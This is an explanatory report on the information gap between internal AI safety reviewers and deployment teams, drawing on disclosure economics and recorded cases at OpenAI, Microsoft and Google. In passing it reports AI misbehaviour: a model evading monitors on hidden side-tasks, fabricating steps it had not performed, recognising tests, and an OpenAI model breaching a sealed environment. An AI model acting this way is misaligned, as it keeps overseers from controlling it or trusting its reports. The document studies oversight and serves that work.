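# Information asymmetry between internal safety reviewers and deployment teams at AI companies

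## Who reviews an AI release, and what does each side know?

Before an AI company sells a new model or lets its own staff use it, a safety reviewer inside the company has to judge whether the model is safe enough. The reviewer, who may be a person or a committee, studies the test results and recommends going ahead, adding protections or waiting. The decision-maker, an executive or board, has the final say. The deployment team (the research, engineering and product staff who built the model and prepare it for use) often knows far more about the model than the reviewer does, because its members trained it, may have tested it, and hold the files on their systems.

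Economists call it an information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another does not. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. For example, an engineer might report a final score and leave out the runs that crashed, perhaps only because the form had a single box for the score. Outsiders rarely see the review process first-hand. Most public knowledge of it comes from the companies' own documents, and companies have reasons to describe their procedures favourably.

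### One model's path to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the path of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in unusual detail. A system card is the public document in which an AI company sets out what a model can do and how staff tested it.

During training, staff saved snapshots of the model (checkpoints). They also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers learn little about dangerous abilities from a model that refuses dangerous requests. Early signs suggested a large jump in ability, and Anthropic, for the first time, kept the model out of its agentic tools for 24 hours. These tools let a model run commands and edit files by itself. Meanwhile, specialists in alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend), interpretability (what happens inside it) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. For example, they replayed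 a week of real internal coding requests and tried to get the model to smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Research leaders received the findings as a single recommendation, and internal use began on February 24, 2026. Staff could start using earlier models as soon as a snapshot looked ready on the tests run during training.

A slower assessment followed. Under Anthropic's procedure, subject-matter experts write up what the model can do, colleagues comment, and the material goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who determines how the new model changes the company's published assessment of catastrophic risk. Outside testers, including government bodies, also contributed results. Anthropic then decided not to sell the model generally, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to a small group of partners for defensive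 work. It published the card on April 7. It is unclear who chose to restrict the model, because Anthropic wrote only "we decided". The company added that its risk policy had not required the restriction.

OpenAI divides the work similarly. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, sets out three stages (research in sealed environments, internal deployment, external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, and may also be overseen by a board committee. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on severe risks, staff compile test results into a report for the advisory group, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and it says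 the two frameworks together describe its practices.

These arrangements are changing. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, but OpenAI said the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

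At both companies, raw results are compiled at least once before they reach the top. The compilers need not belong to the deployment team. Anthropic's 24-hour group came from safety and security specialties, and the same researcher may well help train a model and also test it, so the two sides are not fully separate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats justifying a release as a matter of both documenting the reasoning and validating it, and notes calls to base the justification on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Compiling therefore still matters, because a reviewer can follow documented reasoning in a summary but needs the underlying material to validate it.

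### What the evidence consists of

There is a lot of that material. When OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to admit outside assessors, it said they might receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with the staff responsible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the list in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Companies publish little about which team controls which files, so the middle column below is partly inferred from who does the work.

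| Kind of evidence | Who usually holds it | What the reader of a summary may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Staff who build and run the tests | Failed runs, repeated attempts, tests that staff dropped |
| Transcripts (the full record of what a model wrote and did) | The same staff | How the model succeeded or failed, and whether it cheated |
| Elicitation settings (prompts, tools, time allowed) | The same staff | Whether a stronger set-up would have raised the score |
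| Checkpoints | Training staff | Which version took the test, and how it differs from the one for release |
| Monitoring logs | Security and monitoring staff | Near misses, and activity outside the monitors' reach |
| Safeguard tests | Safeguard engineers and the testers who attack their work | Which parts the testers attacked, and for how long |
| Incident records | Security staff and the team running the model | Early warnings, disputed causes, unfinished repairs |

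Elicitation, testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, is probably the easiest of these to overlook. Weak elicitation understates capability, and the score alone doesn't show that this happened. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model. Anthropic ran its automated biology and chemistry tests on several Mythos Preview snapshots, including a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score for each test. That is a cautious choice, but readers couldn't detect it from the score alone.

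Expert red-teaming (deliberate probing for dangerous behaviour) and trials of how much the model helps people with harmful tasks take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of the model. It argued from the automated results that this snapshot had comparable abilities to the released model. The argument may be sound, but a reviewer would need both sets of results to check it.

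Loose wording in a report on a safeguard test can mislead readers about what was tested. Three days after publishing its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) amended the text to make clear that red-teamers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. Readers of the first version could easily have assumed that the test covered more, while the people who ran it presumably knew its scope all along.

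Even a reviewer with complete files would have to guess how a model behaves in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes combining fixed tests, observations from training and live use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour, because each method misses things. A model may also recognise a test and act differently. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", a behaviour it discusses in connection with test awareness, respected warnings more often in live use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in live use. A reviewer could therefore trust such a test to rank two models while doubting the failure rate it gives for either.

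### The same score, read twice

In a hypothetical example, a company tests a model on 50 hacking tasks and has agreed to add safeguards if it solves 35% or more. The reviewer receives a one-line result of 10 tasks solved, or 20%, which looks comfortably below the threshold.

Then the reviewer opens the run files. In 12 tasks the test software crashed before the model had done anything. In 10 others the model refused, because the testers had used the version with safety training instead of a helpful-only one. The model made a real attempt at only 28 of the 50 tasks and solved 10 of them, about 36%. Depending on how many of the 22 untested tasks it could solve, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 20% to 64%. The reported 20% is arithmetically correct, but it is the lowest score that fits the evidence. The run files don't prove that the model crosses the threshold, since the untested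 tasks could be the hard ones, but they give the reviewer a good reason to ask for a rerun, which the one-line report did not.

### Access, time, expertise and authority

A reviewer needs direct access to the run files so that they don't have to ask the team under review for evidence. They also need time to read the files, the expertise to tell a refusal from a failure, and the authority to have the test rerun.

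Reviewers don't have time to read everything that testing produces. For the alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, testing generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts, and Anthropic's experts read hundreds or thousands of them by hand. Automated tools screened much of the rest, and a reviewer has to either trust those results or check them. Anthropic concluded that its 24-hour window had led staff to focus on the most blatant failures.

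Expertise is harder to judge from outside. Reading a virology trial takes different training from reading a network log, and OpenAI's framework lets its reviewing committee seek independent expert opinion on the evidence it receives. The need for expert judgment may be growing. Anthropic says Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of many of the company's most objective tests, and that the company's judgments now rely more on trends and on staff impressions, which it calls "inherently subjective".

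Lacking authority is a different problem from lacking information. An executive who weighs the risk differently can still overrule a reviewer who has read and understood everything and objected. Disclosing more to the reviewer would not settle that disagreement, because it is about the decision. Shortages of time and expertise act much like a shortage of access, because the reviewer still does not know what is in the available evidence.

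### When the safety staff know more

Reviewers can also know more than the leaders they advise. After Anthropic's 24-hour check, the specialists who had run the dozen assessments knew details that leaders reading a single recommendation might not. For example, the early snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor flagging them, and it sometimes made up steps it had not performed. The specialists still recommended going ahead. Anthropic does not say how much of the detail reached the leaders, and a short recommendation could have left them more confident than the specialists were.

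Monitoring produces the same effect on a smaller scale. In September 2026 an OpenAI model reached the live internet from an environment meant to be sealed. The company's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a human responder began work three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The responder very likely knew more about the breach then than any product manager at the company.

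Sometimes neither the reviewers nor the deployment team know how risky a model is. Anthropic says it was unaware of the level of risk from early versions of Mythos Preview when it first used them internally, because its automated tests struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers. Better access to existing files would not have helped, because none of them contained that information yet.

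### Companies and governments

Writers on AI policy often use "information asymmetry" to mean the gap in knowledge between AI companies and the governments that oversee them, rather than between teams within a company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term this way, noting that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how models did on internal tests, while policymakers often do not. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists internal use cases, evaluation results and incident reports as the information regulators need, and acknowledges that companies legitimately fear leaks to competitors.

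Legal duties are beginning to address the gap between companies and outsiders. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company could comply in full while its own reviewer works from a two-page digest, or show its reviewer everything and the state very little. The two gaps are still related, because a company can only pass on information that someone inside has collected. Charnock and colleagues also expect greater openness to reassure board members and safety teams as well as outsiders.

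### Why review cannot wait for the release date

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often before the public can use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, limit the term to systems available only inside the developer, while Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research or maintaining training infrastructure, even if customers can use it too.

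A review timed to public release can come late. The system card for Mythos Preview came out six weeks after internal use began. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), the research organisation METR argued that tests before release suit products that mainly endanger their customers. A powerful AI model can do harm before it has any customers if thieves steal it, employees misuse it, or it pursues goals that nobody intended. METR still wanted tests before release, but asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. The news site Transformer pointed out in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* that staff may also be working with versions that lack the public model's guardrails.

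Some models may never go through a release review. Stix and colleagues think companies could keep their most advanced systems internal for as long as they use them. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public deployment. These are forecasts from a small sample, but companies have an obvious incentive to keep such models internal.

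OpenAI now treats the period before a model's release as dangerous in itself. In August 2026, it said that early tests of Astra, then unreleased, could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its framework, and it tightened internal security controls while development continued. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company linked the growing risks of developing and testing models internally to the models' increasing capability.

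The drawback of earlier review is that less evidence exists. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose unwanted behaviour appeared only during limited internal use, after the existing tests had missed it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited use. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. Similarly, Anthropic's 24-hour check missed the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview, which emerged later in monitored use. A reviewer who must decide before internal deployment therefore has the least evidence, because much of it appears only when staff start using the model. The people who use the model most see that evidence first, and they are often the same engineers and researchers who hope to release it.

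## How does having less evidence weaken a reviewer?

Engineers who hope to release a model see its failures before anyone else and have an obvious motive to keep the worst results to themselves. Economists began modelling this kind of problem in the early 1980s, mostly with salesmen and company managers in mind. Their first, reassuring answer was that a reviewer who treats silence as bad news should be able to get the team to disclose everything.

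### Why distrust should bring everything out

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the exact number.

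The same reasoning applies to a release review. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the team knows the risk and wants the reviewer's estimate to be as low as possible. If every team kept quiet, the reviewer would estimate the average, 0.5. Teams with a risk below 0.5 would then gain by showing their results. Once they do, only teams above 0.5 stay quiet, and the reviewer's estimate for a silent team rises to 0.75. Teams between 0.5 and 0.75 then disclose too, which raises the estimate to 0.875, and so on until only a team with the worst possible model has nothing to gain from disclosure.

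Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any piece of data about his product but cannot misreport it. He also had regulators and regulated firms in mind. He stated the demanding assumption that the buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." Grossman's buyers are in a similar position because they know that the seller has counted. Safety reviewers often lack that kind of knowledge. They know that a final score exists because company procedure requires one, but they may have no idea that an engineer tested an earlier checkpoint and got an alarming answer.

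Grossman leaves out information that is too hard to explain. He mentions a doctor who would have to give a patient years of medical training before the patient could appreciate his work on ulcers. The doctor may instead claim to be the best in the world, which nobody can easily check. A reviewer who receives raw virology results with no training in virology is in much the same position as the patient.

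Disclosure can also take the team time, for example to clean up logs. If teams would accept a risk estimate 0.1 higher to avoid that work, they will hide any result above 0.8, even though the reviewer knows the results exist. The harm is limited because the reviewer still treats silence as a sign of high risk and estimates the risk at 0.9.

### When the evidence may not exist

The damage is greater when the reviewer doesn't know whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that contains no trade secrets. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains the answer now associated with Dye. Some managers have no information and can't prove it. Their firms are average on the whole, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. Lecture slides from Duke University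 (2025) call this the "benefit of doubt". Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, likewise found that investors' doubt about what silence means leads to partial disclosure.

To see how much this matters for a release review, keep the scale from 0 to 1 but let the team have evidence with probability p. It discloses any result below some threshold t and hides the rest. A team whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so t has to equal the reviewer's estimate of a silent model's risk. Silent models are a mixture. A share 1 − p have no evidence and an average risk of 1/2. A share p(1 − t) have evidence that the team is hiding, and their average risk is (1 + t)/2. Setting t equal to the average of the mixture gives

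t = [(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] / [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)]

which simplifies to pt² − 2t + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is

t = (1 − √(1 − p))/p

If the probability p that a team has evidence is 0.75, the threshold t above which teams hide their results is 2/3. Out of 100 models, 75 have evidence. Their teams disclose the 50 results below 2/3 and hide the other 25, which have an average risk of 5/6. The remaining 25 models have no evidence and an average risk of 1/2. The reviewer cannot tell which of the 50 silent teams are hiding results and which have none, so the reviewer estimates each model's risk as 2/3, the average across both groups.

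Suppose the reviewerblocks any model with an estimated risk above 0.7. A model passes if its team discloses nothing, because the reviewer then estimates its risk at 2/3. In 0.75 × 0.3 = 22.5% of all cases, the team knows that the risk exceeds 0.7, and the company still releases the model. It also releases another 7.5% of models that exceed the limit without anyone knowing. Teams disclose only results below 2/3, so the review never blocks anything.

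The reviewer's estimate of 2/3 is correct, since that is the average risk of models about which the team stays silent. Smith also cites a result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer about the value of firms. Applied to the risk of models, it means that 2/3 is the highest estimate a reviewer can justify from the team's silence, whatever pattern of concealment the reviewer suspects.

When p rises above about 0.82, the estimate for a silent team passes 0.7 and the reviewer starts to block. At p = 0.9, the reviewer blocks every silent model, including the 10 in 100 whose teams honestly have no results to share. Those 10 are blocked because other teams conceal their results, though seven of them would have been under the limit.

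If the reviewer can see whether the team ran the tests, the team can't get approval by hiding bad results. A team with a completed test on record and no results to show is in the same position as the apple seller, so the reviewer blocks the 22.5%. The 7.5% that nobody has tested still pass, since their average risk is 0.5. The record would also have to show whether each test produced a usable result. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's investigation is occasionally inconclusive, and sellers with bad results stay silent so that buyers will think theirs was too.

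### Selective reports and weak tests

Teams usually hand over some evidence, and the reviewer has to work out what they left out. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k pieces of data when the salesman has a larger number, N. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer discounts the report correctly, but only because he knows N.

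For example, imagine a test so noisy that its result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the model's real risk. A single run that comes out at 0.1 looks impressive, but if a team runs the test nine times, the lowest result will be 0.1 on average. A reviewer who sees only "0.1" can't tell whether the team ran the test once or nine times, but could with a register of test runs. The team needn't be dishonest, since engineers who believe that the first eight runs had configuration problems might sincerely report the ninth as the real result.

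A team can also shape the evidence by choosing the test, even if it reports every result. Suppose 40 of every 100 models are safe enough to release, and the reviewer approves a model if it is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. Without a test, the reviewer blocks them all. The team picks a test that passes all 40 safe models and 40 of the 60 unsafe ones. A model that passes is now exactly as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the reviewer approves 80 models, half of them unsafe. The reviewer may know exactly how weak the test is, but without the power to demand a better one, has no other evidence to use.

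Weak elicitation can have this effect whether or not anyone intends it. A capability score is a lower bound, like the seller's "at least six apples". Grossman's buyers could treat six as the exact number because the seller wanted to claim as many apples as possible. A deployment team would usually prefer its model to look less capable of hacking, so the true figure may be well above the score. A sceptical reviewer should assume the worst result that fits the evidence, which in the earlier hacking example would be 64% instead of the reported 20%. The reviewer can only make this correction if they know that 22 tasks went untested.

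### Advice that the reviewer cannot check

In all these cases, the reviewer could trust that the evidence they received was genuine. But colleagues also tell each other many things that nobody can verify, such as an engineer's opinion that some strange behaviour is probably a bug in the test. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats such talk as a separate branch of the theory, one that began largely with *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982).

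In Crawford and Sobel's (1982) model, a well-informed sender reports to a receiver, who makes a decision that affects both of them. The receiver knows what the sender wants and allows for it. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies. If the two sides settle on the most detailed reporting available, the receiver does better the more similar their preferences are. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

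The more the team wants to lower the reviewer's estimate, the vaguer its advice becomes. In a simple case, risk is again equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The reviewer wants an accurate estimate, the team wants one 0.1 below the truth, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the estimate it wants. The team can then send at most two credible messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7", which lead the reviewer to estimate the risk at 0.35 or 0.85. If the risk is exactly 0.7, the team wants an estimate of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. The reviewer can believe the messages because the team prefers the first when the risk is below 0.7 and the second when it is above. The team can credibly distinguish up to five ranges if it wants to lower the estimate by only 0.02, but the reviewer learns nothing from it if it wants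 to lower the estimate by 0.25 or more.

The range below 0.7 covers more than twice as much of the scale as the range above it, so the team's reassurance is less precise than its warning. A reviewer should therefore give more weight to an engineer who volunteers a worry about their own model than to one who says the model is fine.

Workplace advice is rarely free of consequences for the person giving it, since an engineer who signs a false statement may lose their job. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second channel in which misreporting is penalized. It finds that as the penalty becomes small, the model comes arbitrarily close to cheap talk, in which misreporting carries no penalty. A signature therefore helps the reviewer only if signing a false statement has consequences.

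### The right to decide and control of the decision

A reviewer who lacks information can lose control of a decision without losing any formal power. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a subordinate looks into several projects and recommends one. The superior can investigate too. If she learns the facts, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves the recommendation, because she might choose something worse on her own. The subordinate then has real authority over the decision.

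For instance, a reviewer who formally decides every release might manage to investigate one in five thoroughly, while the team understands its model nine times out of ten. The reviewer then decides 20% of releases on their own judgment and follows the team's recommendation on another 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither side knows enough and the release does not go ahead.

Safety reviewers in AI companies often only advise an executive, who makes the decision. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar chain in ordinary companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board, which top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. An executive who approves a reviewer's recommendation may likewise be approving the deployment team's account of its own model.

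The superior loses more control when she has too many subordinates to supervise or too little time. Aghion and Tirole consider a product that will soon be obsolete, where every day of investigation uses up part of its useful life. The superior stops investigating and approves sooner when that life is shorter, and if she trusts the subordinate enough she doesn't check at all. AI companies replace their models quickly, so their reviewers probably feel this pressure strongly.

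Late evidence makes the problem worse. Aghion and Tirole observe that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. A reviewer who receives 4,000 transcripts the evening before a launch meeting has access to them but can't make much use of it. The delay may be innocent, since some tests take weeks. *Not Only What But also When* points out that outsiders can be unsure whether a company has learned something, what it learned, and when. A reviewer who gets a bad result on Friday may not know whether the team saw it on Thursday or three weeks earlier.

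Delay could also count against a proposal. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out formally, that subordinates would mainly want to delay projects their superior would dislike, so a late proposal might deserve extra scrutiny. A reviewer can only give it that scrutiny if the launch date can move.

Giving the reviewer a veto can make people less willing to share information with them. In the model, when goals differ sharply, a subordinate tells a superior less if she can overrule him, because he fears what she will do once she is well informed. Similarly, an engineer who expects a reviewer to overreact might stop mentioning odd results over lunch. A reviewer with direct access to the files can still see the results, but one who relies on staff to volunteer information may learn less with a stronger veto.

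### Who has to prove what

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an uninformed superior approves her subordinate's recommendation because even a project she would not have chosen leaves her no worse off than doing nothing. That assumption looks doubtful for an AI model that might help someone build a weapon. In a footnote, they consider a case where one of the projects would harm her. Even if she starts with no information, she can then use her right to decide to get some, by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate produces hard evidence that rules out the harmful project.

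A company makes the same choice when it decides who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is missing. Under "block unless shown safe", the team needs evidence to proceed, while under "release unless shown unsafe", the reviewer needs evidence to stop the release, and the team holds that evidence. The comparison below applies both rules to the 100 models in the worked example, with the same limit of 0.7.

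| How the company treats silence | Models over the limit that it releases | Models under the limit that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer estimates the risk of a silent model | 30 (the team knows about 22.5) | 0 |
| The reviewer also sees whether results exist | 7.5 (nobody knows) | 0 |
| Release unless shown unsafe | 30 (the team knows about 22.5) | 0 |
| Block unless shown safe | 0 | 17.5 |

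The first and third rows match only because a quarter of the teams have no evidence. If every team had results and the reviewer knew it, a reviewer free to act on suspicion would get full disclosure and release no model over the limit. Under "release unless shown unsafe", the company would still release all 30 models over the limit, and the teams would know that each one was over. Grossman's argument works because buyers can refuse to pay for a box when the seller won't say what is in it. Under this rule, the reviewer can't refuse a model when the team shows no evidence.

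The problem can start earlier, if a reviewer needs evidence of danger before anyone will run the test that could reveal it. NASA engineers faced something similar in 2003, when managers turned down their requests for images of the space shuttle Columbia's wing.

The second row's apparent advantage assumes that the amount of testing is fixed. A team that could choose would rather not test at all, because the reviewer assigns an untested model a risk of 0.5 and approves it. As before, all 30 models over the limit would then be released, but nobody would know they were over it. "Block unless shown safe" gives the team a reason to test. It also blocks 17.5 acceptable models, though perhaps only until somebody runs the tests.

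The stricter rule also makes weak tests more attractive, since a team can "show" that a model is safe with a test that nearly every model would pass. The rule can work only if the company specifies which tests count and how hard the testers must try, and the reviewer can see the test settings. Even then, someone has to judge how much evidence is enough. This judgment looks easier than it is in the theoretical models, because they treat risk as a single number that a good test reveals.

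### Where the models fit badly

The worked example assumes that teams care only about looking safe. Real engineers presumably also don't want to release something dangerous, and they will face the same reviewer again with the next model. Smith notes that company managers often disclose bad news, and he cites an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that they do so more often than these disclosure models can explain. He suggests that managers want a reputation for candour and may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. An AI team has similar reasons to speak up, since a hidden result may come out after release. The 22.5% therefore illustrates how concealment can work, not how often it happens.

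Reviewers still need to check the work of teams that share their goals. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior investigates less when her interests are closer to the subordinate's. That is sensible if the main danger is a conflict of interest, but it also makes an honest mistake by a trusted team more likely to get through.

Smith thinks Dye's model fits drug companies well, because trial results arrive at times that outsiders can't predict, but fits earnings forecasts less well, since a firm can hardly know nothing about its own earnings. AI testing seems to include both situations. A reviewer can expect results from a test that company policy requires, so silence about it should look suspicious. Exploratory work is more like a drug trial, where silence could mean that engineers found something alarming or that they didn't look.

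A team may also fail to recognise what matters. Milgrom's argument only works if everyone can rank the evidence from good to bad, and safety evidence often can't be ranked that way. OpenAI's metagaming results, for example, would have been easy to misread. An engineer might leave out a transcript because it looks like a glitch, when a reviewer with different training would have spotted the problem. Suspicion is little help here because the team isn't knowingly hiding anything, so the reviewer needs to see the transcript.

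Evidence is often missing because nobody ran the test or the software failed. In those cases, the reviewer's estimate depends less on the team's motives than on whether bad results are more likely to go missing. If runs crash at random, the missing results are no worse than average, and the reviewer can estimate 0.5. But a test environment might crash more often when a model tries something drastic, such as deleting files that the test depends on. The missing results would then be worse than the remaining ones, just as if someone had hidden them. Even a reviewer who trusts the whole team would need to know which runs crashed.

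## What do recorded cases at AI companies show?

Recorded disputes over AI releases involve four kinds of failure. A company can bypass the review and release a model before any reviewer has judged it. Someone can withhold or misdescribe evidence. The company may never gather the evidence because nobody ran the test or watched the logs. A decision-maker can also see the evidence and overrule the reviewer. Access to existing files mainly helps when evidence is withheld or misdescribed. Some disputes involve more than one failure, and in others the two sides disagree about which one occurred.

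Most of the cases concern OpenAI. Much of the evidence comes from former employees, unnamed staff and witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and several of these people had fallen out with its leaders.

### A test that skipped the safety board

By 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to review new models for major risks before their public release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman.

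That year Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told The New York Times that some colleagues believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had heard that Microsoft started the test without the safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of this through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. The blogger JL (2024) reposted the newspaper's updated story.

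In the update, Microsoft changed its answer. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, first said that the India tests had used no OpenAI model, and the NZ Herald's version of the story has only his denial. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and that Microsoft disputed it. After publication, Shaw confirmed that Bing had run "a small flight" (a limited trial) that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but that approval came later. Anyone who checked the company's answer in the first few days would have had good reason to drop the complaint.

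The bypass is among the best-established facts in these disputes because Microsoft admitted it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on preparing for advanced AI, also described it in court in 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said the model itself posed no huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

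Microsoft ran the test and presumably held the records of how Bing behaved. A right to read those records would not have helped the safety board at the start, because its members apparently didn't know the records existed. Their response once they knew is less clear. Shaw's "later approval" and Kokotajlo's complaint that the members did nothing could describe the same decision, and neither man said what evidence the members looked at. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied to the wider story by defending the company's safety record and its scientific approach to risk.

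OpenAI's directors also lacked information about the test, but in their case the evidence was withheld. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes The New Yorker's account of how one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it. An employee pulled her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, though somebody at OpenAI clearly had the information by then. The account doesn't establish why Altman left it out.

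### What Altman said about approvals

The directors had another reason to doubt what they heard about safety reviews. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, a director who specialised in AI policy, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports a similar account from Ronan Farrow of The New Yorker, who adds that Toner found out by asking for the documentation.

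If these accounts are right, this is a case of misdescribed evidence. The safety board knew what it had approved, but the directors had only Altman's word until one of them asked for the paperwork, which settled the matter. Hagey based her account on dozens of interviews with insiders, as Al-Sibai notes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. The New Yorker's account agrees with hers on the main point, but the two may share sources, since few people attended the meeting. The approval records are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Altman lied, misremembered or had received bad information.

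A second dispute about approvals involved Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She testified in a sworn video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that, after checking with Kwon, she put the model through the review to be safe.

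Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*. Mowshowitz writes as though the company skipped the review, and he thinks skipping it would have been defensible in itself. If Murati's testimony is accurate, the review went ahead, and the episode was a near miss. She could prevent the bypass because she was senior enough to question the general counsel directly. A junior reviewer who received the same message might well have accepted it.

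An OpenAI representative called the GPT-4 Turbo episode "not a big deal". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that the company also argues Musk's lawsuit is mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to his own AI company. That motive could explain why Musk's lawyers raised the subject, but it doesn't refute Murati's testimony about what Altman told her.

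OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and he returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and felt it had no effective oversight of the company, according to Silicon UK. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that they did not trust the information they received enough to make informed decisions.

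A law firm's review found that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", according to a summary OpenAI published (Fortune, 2024). This finding is compatible with the earlier account, because a director can distrust a chief executive's reports about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

### The risk assessment of Google's Bard

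Google's chatbot Bard is the main case from outside OpenAI, and it comes closest to what the economic models describe. In April 2023 The New York Times reported, in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*, that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch the month before because they thought Bard produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that Jen Gennai, who led the responsible innovation group, removed the recommendation against launching from the reviewers' risk assessment and played down the risks.

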